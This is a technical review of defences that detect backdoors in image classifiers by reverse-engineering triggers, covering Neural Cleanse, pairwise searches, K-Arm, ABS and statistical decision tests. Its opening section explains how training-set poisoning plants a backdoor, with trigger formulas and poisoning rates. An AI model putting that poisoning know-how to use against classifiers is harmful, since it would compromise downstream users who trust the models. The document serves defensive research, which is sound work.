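# Detecting backdoored image classifiers by reverse-engineering the trigger, without training data or clean reference models

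## What the downstream user has, and what they are looking for

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier so that it works normally until an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier then outputs the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. The source classes are those whose images the attacker wants misclassified. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on deep neural networks in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from the fact that training can take weeks of computation on many graphics processors, so many users hand the job to a cloud provider or download a pre-trained network and adapt it. Either way, they use a network that somebody else trained.

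The downstream user receives a finished classifier and has to decide whether to trust it. A reverse-engineering defence (RED) is designed for this user, who works backwards from the classifier to find patterns that would act as triggers, then uses the results to judge whether the classifier has a backdoor.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training set. They add the trigger to a small number of images from the source classes, label them all as the target class, and mix them in with the correctly labeled images. In the original demonstrations, the poisoned images included a handwritten 7 with a few altered pixels in the corner, labeled "1", and a stop sign with a sunflower sticker, labeled "speed limit".

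Nothing else about the training has to change. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that the trainer minimises as the ordinary loss, split into two sums:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x′), t) over the poisoned images

Here f(x) is the network's output for an image x, y is the correct label, x′ is an image carrying the trigger, t is the target class, and L measures how far an output is from its label. The first sum measures error on the real task. The second falls only when the network assigns the poisoned images to class t. Apart from the trigger, those images look just like images that the first sum trains the network to label differently. The easiest way to make both sums small is therefore to output t whenever the trigger is present and classify the image normally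 otherwise, and the network learns this shortcut.

A vendor's honest assurance that a model is clean can be wrong, because the trainer need not be the attacker or even know about the attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers build large datasets by scraping anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an outsider can leave corrupted images for the scrapers to collect.

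An attack's success rate is the share of source-class test images that the classifier assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test images without the trigger. The attacker wants a high success rate and the same clean accuracy the classifier would have had without the attack, and both are easy to achieve. For the BadNets attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues report a success rate above 99% with a tenth of the training set poisoned, while accuracy on clean digits fell by 0.17%. In another digit experiment from the same year, poisoning only 1.4% of the training set gave a success rate of 99.2%, with clean accuracy at 97.72%, compared with 97.97% for an untampered network. In a face-recognition experiment where the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses, poisoning roughly one image in ten thousand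 gave a success rate above 90%.

Success rates and poisoning rates should be compared with care, because papers define them differently. Guo and colleagues measure success over images from every class except the target, so a backdoor that works perfectly on one of nine source classes and fails on the rest would score only about 11%. They give the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, whereas Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, give it as a share of the target class, so adding 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones in that class makes a rate of 9.1%.

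A validation test does not help the user detect a backdoor, because the test images are correctly labelled and none carries the trigger. The test therefore measures only clean accuracy, which the attack barely changes. In the second digit experiment, the backdoored network scored 97.72%, while a clean network would have reached 97.97%. A user who sees only the first figure cannot tell that any accuracy was lost.

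### Two ways of putting a trigger into an image

The rule by which the attacker puts the trigger into an image is the embedding function. Two kinds dominate the literature on REDs. Take an image x as a grid of pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An additive trigger v is a second grid of the same size, which the attacker adds to the image:

x′ = clip(x + v)

The clip operation moves any value that the addition pushes outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. One additive trigger that Xiang and colleagues used in 2022 is a chessboard pattern over the whole image, which raises one of every two adjacent pixels by 3/255 in all colour channels. This change is about 1.2% of the full range and is too faint to see.

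A patch trigger replaces part of the image instead:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · u

The mask m is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, u holds the contents of the patch, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the same researchers used a 3×3 patch of a single colour or of noise, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels. They placed it near the edge, in the same position in every poisoned image.

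A RED looks for small patterns, but size is measured differently for patches and additive triggers. A patch is small if it covers few pixels, that is, if its mask has a low sum. The size of an additive trigger v is usually measured by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The chessboard changes 1,536 values across a 32×32 colour image and has a norm of about 0.46. Another trigger from the same experiments has a similar norm, about 0.34, although it brightens only one pixel, by 50/255 in each channel.

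On two-class problems built from every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the additive triggers had an average success rate of 95.7% and the patches 99.2%. Attackers can also use other embedding functions, such as blending a pattern into the picture or slightly warping it. A search that assumes one of the two formulas above has trouble with these.

The formulas also show why a user cannot find the trigger by guessing. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10^65 possible patches, each with 900 possible positions. Many similar patches would presumably set off the backdoor too, but guessing is still hopeless, so the user has to use the classifier to guide the search.

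### When a defender can step in

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, distinguish three stages at which a defence can be applied: before or during training, after training, and while the classifier is in use. The defender has different resources at each stage.

Whoever has the training set can try to cleanse it before or during training. In one method, activation clustering, the defender runs all the training images of a class through the trained network, records the values in its last hidden layer and splits them into two clusters. If one cluster is suspiciously small, the defender treats its images as poisoned, deletes them and retrains the network. The downstream user cannot do this because they do not have the training set. The vendor may regard it as proprietary, or, if the system is old, nobody may have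 kept it.

A defender can check each incoming image while the classifier is in use. A detector called STRIP does this by blending the image with a series of clean ones. The classifier's predictions for blends of an ordinary image are scattered, but it tends to keep assigning blends of an image with a trigger to the target class, however much the defender mixes in. A hundred clean images are enough, so many downstream users could run this check. According to Guo and colleagues, though, it takes more than six times as long as running the classifier itself. A more basic drawback is that STRIP can raise an alarm only after somebody has used the trigger, which is late for a user deciding whether to install the classifier or build it into a phone app for millions of people.

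This leaves the period after training and before use, when the user has the finished network and time to examine it. Not every defence for this period suits the user's position either. One family tries to destroy any backdoor without first testing for one, either by retraining the network a little on clean images (fine-tuning) or by pruning neurons that clean images seldom activate. Xiang and colleagues object in their 2022 paper that pruning noticeably reduces accuracy, may remove neurons from a network that never had a backdoor, and doesn't reveal whether there was one. Fine-tuning needs a large set of clean images.

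A meta-classifier does classify a suspect network as clean or backdoored. The defender trains many networks, some clean and some with deliberate backdoors, feeds them all a set of probe inputs, and trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses. The reported results are good. Guo and colleagues list two such methods, one that detects about 90% of backdoored networks and another that detects close to 100%, with similar rates for correctly identifying clean ones. Both need only the suspect network's outputs during inspection.

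Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MM-BD* that training all those example networks takes a relatively large number of clean images and a great deal of computation. They also warn that a meta-classifier may fail on a type of trigger that was missing from its training examples, though Guo and colleagues report that both methods generalized well to a variety of unfamiliar triggers. This disagreement matters less to the downstream user, who can't train the example networks in the first place. A user with the data and hardware to train dozens of clean classifiers for the task would have little reason to use someone else's classifier.

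The user would also benefit from a reference model, a single classifier for the same task that is known to be clean. They could inspect it first to see what a clean result looks like. But as Wang and colleagues observe, a user who had such a model could just use it in place of the suspect one. The American research agency IARPA did allow labelled example networks, with and without backdoors, in a call for work on detection. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues called such information unrealistic in practice, which seems right for an ordinary user.

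### No training set is not the same as no images

A user "without training data" may have no images at all, or may lack only the training set and still have some images of the right kind. In the 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues give the example of two separate databases of dog breeds, where the vendor trains on one and the user holds the other. Someone with a classifier on their phone may likewise have a few labelled pictures for checking that it works. Such images are called clean here because they are correctly labelled, free of triggers and collected independently of the training set. The user has grounds for thinking them free of triggers because whoever poisoned the training set had no hand in collecting them.

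Inspecting a classifier does not take many images. In their main 2022 experiments, Xiang and colleagues used 20 per class, and in some ten-class tests they used only three per class. CIFAR-10, by comparison, supplies 5,000 per class for training. A user can therefore have enough images to inspect a classifier but far too few to train one. If the classifier is accurate, the images don't even need labels, because the user can sort them by the classifier's own outputs.

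Other users have no images from the domain at all, perhaps because such images are rare or expensive. Detecting a backdoor without any is called data-free detection. It is harder, and most REDs do not attempt it. Most of the detectors for finished classifiers that Wang and colleagues surveyed in 2022 assumed a small clean set covering every class. The REDs that did not assume one used images synthesised from the classifier itself. The detector Wang and colleagues proposed needs no clean images, because it examines the classifier's outputs without reconstructing a trigger.

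REDs also need access to the classifier, usually full access. They search by making small adjustments to a candidate pattern, and the user needs the network's weights to calculate which adjustments help. Someone who has downloaded a model file has the weights. Some methods use only the classifier's outputs, but they need many queries. One that Guo and colleagues describe assumes that the defender can query the classifier an unlimited number of times, so it could be hard to use on a classifier behind a metered web service.

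The user knows almost nothing about any attack, including whether one took place, what the trigger looks like, and which classes it involves. Most REDs make assumptions about some of these unknowns. The user has to pick an embedding function before searching, and many methods, including the one Xiang and colleagues published in 2020, assume there is at most one target class. If such an assumption is false, the inspection may miss a backdoor.

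### What the inspection should return

The user first wants to know whether the classifier has a backdoor. If it does, the inspection should also identify the target class, and preferably the source classes, and estimate the trigger. A user who can get another classifier from a more trustworthy source may need only the first answer, since the sensible course is then to discard the backdoored one. If there is no replacement, the user can distrust predictions of the target class, and can use the estimated trigger to train the network to ignore it or to look for it in incoming images.

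A RED has two steps, a search and a decision. In the search, the user treats each class in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign most clean images from the other classes to it. Some methods search every pair of source and target classes, which for ten classes means 90 searches instead of 10. The search nearly always finds some pattern, because a large enough change to the images will make even a clean network misclassify them. The decision therefore rests on a detection statistic, a number computed from each pattern, which is often just the pattern's size. A real target class should need a far smaller pattern than the others, since the attacker's trigger already sends images into that class. With no clean classifier to show what size is normal, the user has to compare each class with the others in the same network, or find a statistic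 whose threshold works for any task.

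## Searching for a candidate trigger for each class

### A backdoor is a shortcut

A clean network uses many features to tell trucks from frogs, so a picture of a truck normally needs a large change before the network labels it "frog". With a backdoor, a smaller change is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares the backdoor to an extra "trigger" dimension in the space of images. Once an image is far enough along that dimension, the network assigns it to the target class regardless of its other features.

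The search rests on an inequality that follows from this picture. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest single change that sends images from all the other classes to class t, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. If t is the target class, then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i), for every other class i

The first half is certain as long as the trigger works on every image. The second half assumes that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice, and that classes without a backdoor need much larger changes. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes Neural Cleanse and similar defences as searches for the smallest adversarial patch, which is a patch that causes a misclassification when it covers part of any image. Clean networks have adversarial patches too, so the defence works only if those are large compared with triggers. Experiments support this, but it has not been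 proved.

The same assumption appears in earlier work on universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is fitted to one image and can be tiny. Xiang and colleagues based their 2020 detector on the observation that, in a clean network, a perturbation that makes every image of one class be misclassified as another must be much larger than one that does so for a single image.

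Suppose a perturbation v moves 80 of 100 images to class t. For each of those 80 images, the smallest perturbation that works on it alone is no larger than v, so v must be at least as large as the 80th-smallest of the 100 single-image minimums. In practice v usually has to be far larger, because the best direction for one image tends to work poorly for another. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) note in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that the required size grows with the number of images, as several groups had found by experiment. In a backdoored network, however, the images from the source class share a good direction, because training on the poisoned images created one.

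The attacker's trigger doesn't have to be small for defenders to detect the attack. In one test on 25 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, Xiang and colleagues used a chessboard trigger with a Euclidean norm of 1.2. The perturbations that their search found for unattacked pairs of classes were about as large, with an average norm of 1.243. For the attacked pair, the search found a fainter chessboard with an average norm of 0.101, about a twelfth of the trigger's, which was still enough to set off the backdoor. They detected all 25 attacks.

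### Neural Cleanse: one search per class

Neural Cleanse uses the patch formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · u, and treats both the mask m and the contents u as unknowns. For a 32×32 colour image, m has 1,024 values, which all three colour channels share, and u has 3,072.

An attacker's mask contains only zeros and ones, but the search also allows values in between. At a mask value of 0.3, a pixel becomes 70% original image and 30% pattern. The search needs these intermediate values because it improves the candidate by gradient descent, which relies on measuring how the result changes when a value moves slightly. A value restricted to 0 or 1 cannot move slightly. To keep each mask value m between 0 and 1, the program adjusts an unrestricted number w for each pixel and computes m = tanh(w)/2 + 0.5.

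For a putative target class t, the program then minimises

average of −log p(t | x′) over the clean images + λ · (sum of the mask values)

Here p(t | x′) is the probability that the network assigns to class t for the image carrying the candidate trigger. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls towards zero as this probability approaches 1 for every image. The second is the mask's L1 norm, which measures its size and is 16 for a solid 4×4 patch.

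The weight λ controls how heavily the loss penalizes mask size relative to cross-entropy, and a bad choice can make the search fail. Suppose the classifier assigns a clean image a one in ten thousand probability of belonging to t, which makes its cross-entropy about 9.2. With λ at 1, a solid 16-pixel patch adds 16 to the loss, so an empty mask, which leaves the image unchanged, scores better than a patch that works perfectly. With λ at 0.01, the same patch adds only 0.16, so the search will find a patch that works, but the weaker penalty may leave superfluous pixels in it.

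Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images keep going to t. A natural schedule is to raise λ while the success rate stays above the threshold, which squeezes the mask, and to lower it when the rate drops. The full procedure for one class looks like this:

1. Start from an initial mask and pattern, and put them into a batch of clean images from the other classes.
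2. Run the network, compute the loss, and calculate how it would change with each mask and pattern value.
3. Adjust all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues use Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.
4. Check the success rate, adjust λ, and repeat until the mask stops shrinking.
5. Record the smallest mask that met the success threshold, together with its pattern.

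The user repeats this for every class, then runs an outlier test on the mask sizes. Wang and colleagues report that detection is not sensitive to the 99% threshold. They ran most of their searches on training images, which a downstream user does not have. When they repeated the searches with half of the test images, they again separated all six backdoored networks from their clean counterparts.

The researchers had planted or obtained the backdoors themselves, so they could compare the recovered patterns with the real triggers. Four of the networks had BadNets backdoors, each activated by a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks with Trojan backdoors. A Trojan attack doesn't require the original training set. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons in a trained network, then retrains the network to connect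 those neurons to the target class.

| Backdoored network | L1 norm of the attacker's mask | L1 norm of the recovered mask | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

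The last column shows the overlap between the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most for each trigger, calculated as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the BadNets networks, the search found a patch in the right place but somewhat smaller than the attacker's. For the Trojan networks, it found a pattern in a different part of the image that was 6 to 11 times smaller than the attacker's and relied largely on different neurons. All six recovered patterns still had success rates above 97.5%.

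As the inequality implies, the search finds a small change that moves images into the target class, but that change may not be the attacker's trigger. The search also returns only one pattern per class. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same target class, each a white square in a different position on traffic signs, a single run recovered one of them.

### Searching each pair of classes

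Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on images from all the other classes. An attacker may have poisoned only one of them. Xiang and colleagues therefore search every ordered pair of a source class s and a target class t, using the additive formula instead of a patch. For each pair they look for the smallest perturbation v that moves at least a fraction π of the source images:

minimise the size of v, subject to: share of images x from class s with f(clip(x + v)) = t is at least π

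Gradient descent can't solve this as it stands. The share of misclassified images moves in jumps, one image at a time, so a slight change in v usually leaves it the same. They substitute the average probability of class t over the source images, which changes smoothly:

J(v) = −average of p(t | clip(x + v)) over the images from class s

The program starts with v at zero. It repeatedly takes steps of size δ in the direction that lowers J. After each one, it calculates the share of source images that the network assigns to t, and it stops once that share reaches π.

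J does not penalise a large v. The perturbation stays small because it starts at zero, grows with the steps, and stops growing once it works. The user therefore doesn't have to choose λ, but the perturbation may be somewhat larger than the true minimum. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because detection requires only a clear gap between the attacked pair and the others. Detection hardly changed when they tried variants of J, one that counts only the images not yet moved and one that leaves out images the network misclassifies anyway.

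Three settings remain.

If the step size δ is too small, the search takes very long, but if δ is too large, the search may jump well past π in a few moves and return a perturbation much bigger than necessary. The recommended solution is to try several step lengths along the gradient and keep a suitable one.

The fraction π was 0.8 in the main tests. On 25 classifiers with a faint four-pixel trigger, every tested value of π between 0.4 and 0.9 gave a detection rate of at least 80%. Setting π to 1 is risky, because a single image whose classification is hard to change can then make the search fail even for the pair the attacker chose. The program caps the size of v for such cases.

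The detection rate rose with the number of clean images per class up to 25, then levelled off. The main tests used 100 per class, but with 10 per class the rate on the same 25 classifiers was still above 80%.

### Ten searches or ninety

For K classes, Neural Cleanse runs K searches and the pairwise method runs K(K − 1), but the two methods process the same number of images per step when all their searches are counted. With ten classes and 100 images per class, one step of a Neural Cleanse search adds the candidate trigger to 900 images, so ten searches process 9,000. One step of a pairwise search adds it to 100 images, so ninety searches also process 9,000. Xiang and colleagues found the pairwise method faster in practice, at 698 seconds per classifier against 912 for Neural Cleanse, because finding one pattern that moves images from nine classes into the target class takes more steps than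 finding one that moves images from a single class.

When there are many classes, a per-class search can use a fixed sample of images instead of some from every class. Its total time then grows in proportion to the number of classes, K, while the time for a pairwise search still grows with K². Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for a network that recognises 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. That network has about 1.64 million ordered pairs of classes, which would take roughly nine months to search at 14.6 seconds each.

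The CIFAR-10 experiments show what the extra searches add. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 classifiers for each of four cases and ran both detectors on all of them. In the single-source cases, the attacker poisoned only pictures of automobiles, with "truck" as the target class.

| Method | Four-pixel trigger, one source class: detected | Chessboard, one source class: detected | Chessboard, nine source classes: detected | Clean classifiers correctly passed |
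|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise additive search | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.5 | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |

The two methods also differ in their embedding formula and decision rule, and these runs held λ fixed where the original method adjusts it, but the drop from 100% to 16% comes from the number of source classes. Neural Cleanse caught every chessboard attack that involved all nine. A trigger that moves only automobiles to the target class accounts for about 11% of the images in a per-class search. To reach 80%, the search has to move most of the other images as it would for a class without a backdoor. The resulting pattern is large, so the target class no longer stands out.

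A trigger that the attacker planted only in images of automobiles often made the classifier label images from other classes as "truck" too, an effect that Xiang and colleagues call collateral damage. It makes a single-source attack look partly like an attack on many classes, and probably accounts for some of the cases that Neural Cleanse detected.

The norm used to measure the mask's size also affects detection. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the L1 norm with the Euclidean norm in Neural Cleanse, the detection rate for the single-source chessboard backdoor rose from 16% to 64%, but the share of clean classifiers that passed fell from 84% to 72%.

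The gap is not evidence that additive search is better than patch search. The additive method failed on a backdoor that used patch replacement, and succeeded only after Xiang and colleagues moved the search from the image to the network's internal features. Users can also run a patch search on pairs. Wang and colleagues did so for a digit classifier with one source class and found the backdoor. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra computation from a factor of K to a factor of log K, but left evaluation to later work.

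### Spending the effort where it matters

When a classifier has many classes, most of the computation goes into classes that have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues noticed that their search finds an approximate answer in its first few iterations and then refines it. On the network with 1,283 faces, the ranking of the classes by mask size was mostly stable after about 10 iterations. They stopped there and ran the full search only on the 100 classes with the smallest masks, plus 100 random classes to estimate the normal mask size. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3, and the real target class was among those flagged.

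Selecting classes this early proved unreliable. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, tried it on networks from TrojAI, IARPA's backdoor-detection competition. In one network with 14 classes, the target class still had one of the larger masks after 10 steps, so a rule that kept the five classes with the smallest masks discarded it. Across the training sets of the first four rounds, early selection averaged only 58% accuracy.

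K-Arm never discards a class for good. It is named after a standard problem in reinforcement learning, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible backdoor is an "arm". There is one arm for each target class and one for each ordered pair of classes, so a 23-class network has 23 + 506 = 529 arms. K-Arm first gives each arm two rounds of optimisation, where a round means finding a smaller trigger than before. It then works on one arm at a time, favouring those whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly, but it chooses partly at random so that every arm has some chance of another turn. It stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time.

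The rate of shrinkage is useful because the triggers for unattacked classes often shrink well at first and then stop. In one TrojAI network, the target class had a larger trigger than many other classes until the fifth round. K-Arm's reported accuracy gain was 31% over Neural Cleanse and 20% over the neuron-guided method ABS. Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69% for ABS, which would put K-Arm at about 89% if the gains are in percentage points. K-Arm led the competition's leaderboard at the time of submission. It assumes a small trigger, and Shen and colleagues leave large ones, such as filters over the whole image, out of scope.

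ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) avoids searching every class by first looking for suspicious neurons. The user feeds clean images through the network and raises the activation of one internal neuron at a time. A neuron is suspicious if raising its activation sends many kinds of images to the same class. The user then searches for a trigger that excites the suspicious neurons and tests whether it causes the misclassification. This works for single-source attacks without searching every pair of source and target classes.

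ABS depends on finding the right neurons. In one TrojAI network, Shen and colleagues found that the neuron carrying the backdoor ranked 134th, while ABS searched only from the top ten. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found that ABS also missed an ordinary attack with a poisoning rate of 11% and a success rate close to 100%. They conclude that, contrary to the assumption behind ABS, a backdoor seldom depends on one or a few neurons.

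### Steering the search towards plausible triggers

Other changes aim to make the recovered pattern more realistic. A mask can have a low L1 norm and still be a scatter of faint dots that no attacker would use. TABOR, a 2019 extension of Neural Cleanse, adds terms to the loss that penalise masks that are large, scattered, or cover important parts of the image. These terms rule out many false candidates but can also rule out the real trigger. Xiang and colleagues object that TABOR is aimed at a very narrow group of triggers, small compact patches in one of the image's four corners.

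A milder version of the idea is still used. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper about a new attack, runs Neural Cleanse with a small penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. The penalty favours solid patches over scattered dots without fixing the patch's location.

The tanh formula also slows the recovery of pixels that the search has almost removed from the mask. When w changes by a small amount, m changes by 2m(1 − m) times that amount. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when m is 0.01, so a nearly removed pixel responds about 25 times more slowly than one at 0.5. If the search drops the corner containing the trigger early, it may take a long time to bring it back, and may settle on a worse pattern somewhere else. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can get stuck in such local minima and miss even the patch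 backdoors it was designed for.

Similar classes cause a different problem, which better optimisation cannot remove. Pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats may make any network, clean or backdoored, classify them as dogs. In a clean TrojAI network, Shen and colleagues found a small pattern that made the network classify one type of sign as another, and it resembled the symbol on the second sign. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported the network as backdoored.

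K-Arm distinguishes a backdoor from natural similarity between two classes by searching for a trigger in both directions. If classes A and B are merely alike, one small pattern will make the classifier label images of A as B, and another will make it label images of B as A. A backdoor usually works in only one direction, so the reverse requires a large change. An attacker who planted a backdoor in each direction could presumably pass this check.

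Xiang and colleagues use a correction instead. If the network mistakes some images of class s for class t before any perturbation, the search can succeed with a smaller v. They record how the misclassified share grows with the size of v, fit a curve, extend it back to where the share would be zero, and add the extra distance to the size the search found. This helps only when the classifier confuses the two classes. They acknowledge that two classes can be very similar and still have few errors between them.

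### Searching from the outputs alone

A user who can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs cannot calculate gradients, and has to estimate which changes to the mask and pattern help. The most direct method is to change each value slightly, one at a time, and check how the output changes. With 4,096 mask and pattern values, 100 images and 300 steps, this takes about 123 million queries for a single class.

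The user can reduce the number of queries by trying random variations of the whole candidate and moving towards those that raise the probability of class t. With 50 variations per step, the same search takes 1.5 million queries per class, or 15 million for ten classes, though each step is less accurate. The user can also search a simpler family of triggers. A square of a single colour needs only six numbers: two for its position, one for its size and three for its colour. This makes the search much faster, but it will find only backdoors that respond to such squares. B3D (2021) and DeBackdoor (2025) are detectors for users who can only query the classifier.

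The search is even harder if the service returns only a label, without probabilities. With 100 images, the success rate then changes in steps of one percentage point and stays near zero for most candidates. The search therefore has no signal to guide it until it happens to find a pattern that already works on some images.

### Recognising a failed search

If the search misses the backdoor trigger, the mask for the target class is as large as the others and the model looks clean. The user therefore has to check that the search worked before drawing conclusions from the mask sizes.

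Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse can fail badly even with an easy trigger. They used a small white square or triangle, covering 3.5% of the image, to backdoor four large network architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. Every backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse correctly classified both the clean and the backdoored network in only one of the eight combinations, the 19-layer VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged both networks as backdoored in two others and passed both as clean in the remaining five. The gap between clean and backdoored networks narrowed with depth. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which would make the trigger harder to recover. They tested only one pair of networks per combination, so the exact pattern may be partly luck, but results from a 6-layer network are not a reliable guide to a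 100-layer one.

The simplest check is to test the pattern on images that the search did not use. The search adjusts thousands of values, so with ten images per class it can fit the peculiarities of those images. Wang and colleagues set aside half of their test images for this check. If a pattern sends 99% of the images used in the search to the target class but only half of the others, its size is weak evidence of whether that class has a backdoor.

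It also helps to repeat the search from different starting points and keep the smallest pattern that works, because the size of any working pattern is only an upper bound on the minimum. If one run ends with a mask size of 15 and the next with 60, the search is getting stuck, and the other classes need more runs too. Otherwise, one class's trigger may look unusually small just because the search went well only for that class.

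Some searches fail visibly because they never reach the required success rate. When Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, the search found no pattern within the size limit that moved 80% of the images to certain target classes. They discarded those results because the size at which the search stops is arbitrary and would have distorted the comparison between classes.

The appearance of a recovered pattern can be misleading. A compact patch in a corner is good evidence that the search found something an attacker put there, and a cloud of faint specks suggests that it didn't. But the patterns recovered from the two Trojan networks worked even though they looked nothing like the attacker's triggers. *Pick your Poison* shows the opposite error, a recovered pattern with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had attacked. It proposes repairing the network first, in case it has a backdoor,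 and then using the repaired copy to guide the search.

### Which search to use

Published comparisons rank the methods differently. On the TrojAI networks, where the time limit was tight and some backdoors had a single source class, K-Arm did best, followed by ABS and then Neural Cleanse. Qiu and colleagues, who did not test K-Arm and used only backdoors that work on every class, judged Neural Cleanse more robust than ABS despite its failures on deep networks. For a classifier with around ten classes, a search over pairs of classes adds little computation and covers attacks that a per-class search is likely to miss, so a user has little reason to skip it. With hundreds of classes, the search needs some kind of scheduling.

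Researchers who publish new attacks in 2026 still test them against Neural Cleanse, often in a reduced form. *Poison-then-Hide* allows 300 steps per class with λ at 0.02, and stops early once the average confidence in the target class reaches 0.99, which may be before the mask has finished shrinking. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) also uses 300 steps, with λ at 0.01, and saves time on ImageNet by searching only 100 of the 1,000 classes, always including the real target. A user who didn't know the target and picked 100 classes at random would include it only 10% of the time.

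## Deciding by comparing classes, and why two classes are too few

The search gives the user a mask size for every class, or for every pair of classes. Suppose the smallest mask that makes the classifier label images "frog" adds up to 12 pixels. That number alone doesn't show whether the classifier has a backdoor, and the user has no clean classifier for comparison.

REDs therefore compare the suspect classifier's classes with one another. If the attacker chose one target class, the sizes the search finds for all the other classes can serve as the null distribution, because no backdoor targets those classes. The user reports a backdoor if one class's size falls too far outside this distribution.

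### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse measures how far the smallest mask size lies from the median size, using the median absolute deviation (MAD) as the unit. The MAD is the median of the distances between each mask size and the median size. A few extreme values barely change it, whereas a single very small mask would inflate the standard deviation, making that mask harder to detect.

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

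For normally distributed values, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation. An index of 2 therefore means a value roughly two standard deviations from the centre. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the index is above 2.

For example, a hypothetical ten-class classifier might have mask sizes of 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 61. The distances from it are 49, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 14, and their median is 5.5. The smallest mask has an index of 49 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 6.0, which is a clear alarm. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the same mask would score only 2.6.

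Qiu and colleagues write that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. This misreads the 95%, which is the probability that a normally distributed value for a single clean class lies within two standard deviations of the mean. It is not the probability of an attack. The user also picks the smallest mask from many classes. About 2.3% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so ten clean classes with independent mask sizes would produce at least one such value about 21% of the time, and 43 classes about 63%.

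These figures are only a guide, because real mask sizes are not exactly normally distributed or independent, but measured false-alarm rates are also well above 5%. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) compared Neural Cleanse with its own detector and found that Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on 20% of clean classifiers for both German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and on 40% for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

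### Testing all pairs at once

The order-statistic test that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2020 accounts for the number of comparisons. Their search produces a perturbation size d for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of classes. They convert each size to its reciprocal, r = 1/d, so that an unusually small perturbation, which would have little room to stand out near zero, becomes an unusually large number. In the chessboard experiment described earlier, the average norms correspond to reciprocals of about 0.80 for the unattacked pairs and 9.9 for the attacked pair.

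The test then has four steps:

1. Set aside the K − 1 largest reciprocals. If there is only one target class, at most K − 1 pairs lead to it, so any pairs with a backdoor should be in this group.
2. Fit a null distribution to the remaining (K − 1)² reciprocals. Xiang and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers with two adjustable parameters.
3. Calculate the probability that the largest of K(K − 1) draws from this distribution would be at least as large as the largest reciprocal observed, r_max. If G(r) is the probability that one draw falls below r, then p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1)).
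4. Report a backdoor if p is below 0.05. The pair with the largest reciprocal gives the suspected source and target classes.

In a clean classifier, the K − 1 largest reciprocals are ordinary values. If the user fitted a curve to the rest in the second step as though they were the whole sample, the curve would fall off too early and make an ordinary maximum look extreme. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit a conditional distribution. Let r_min be the smallest of the reciprocals set aside, and let g and G be the density and cumulative distribution function of the Gamma distribution. They choose the parameters that maximise the product of g(r) / G(r_min) over the remaining reciprocals. Dividing by G(r_min) allows for ordinary values above the cut-off that the fit leaves out.

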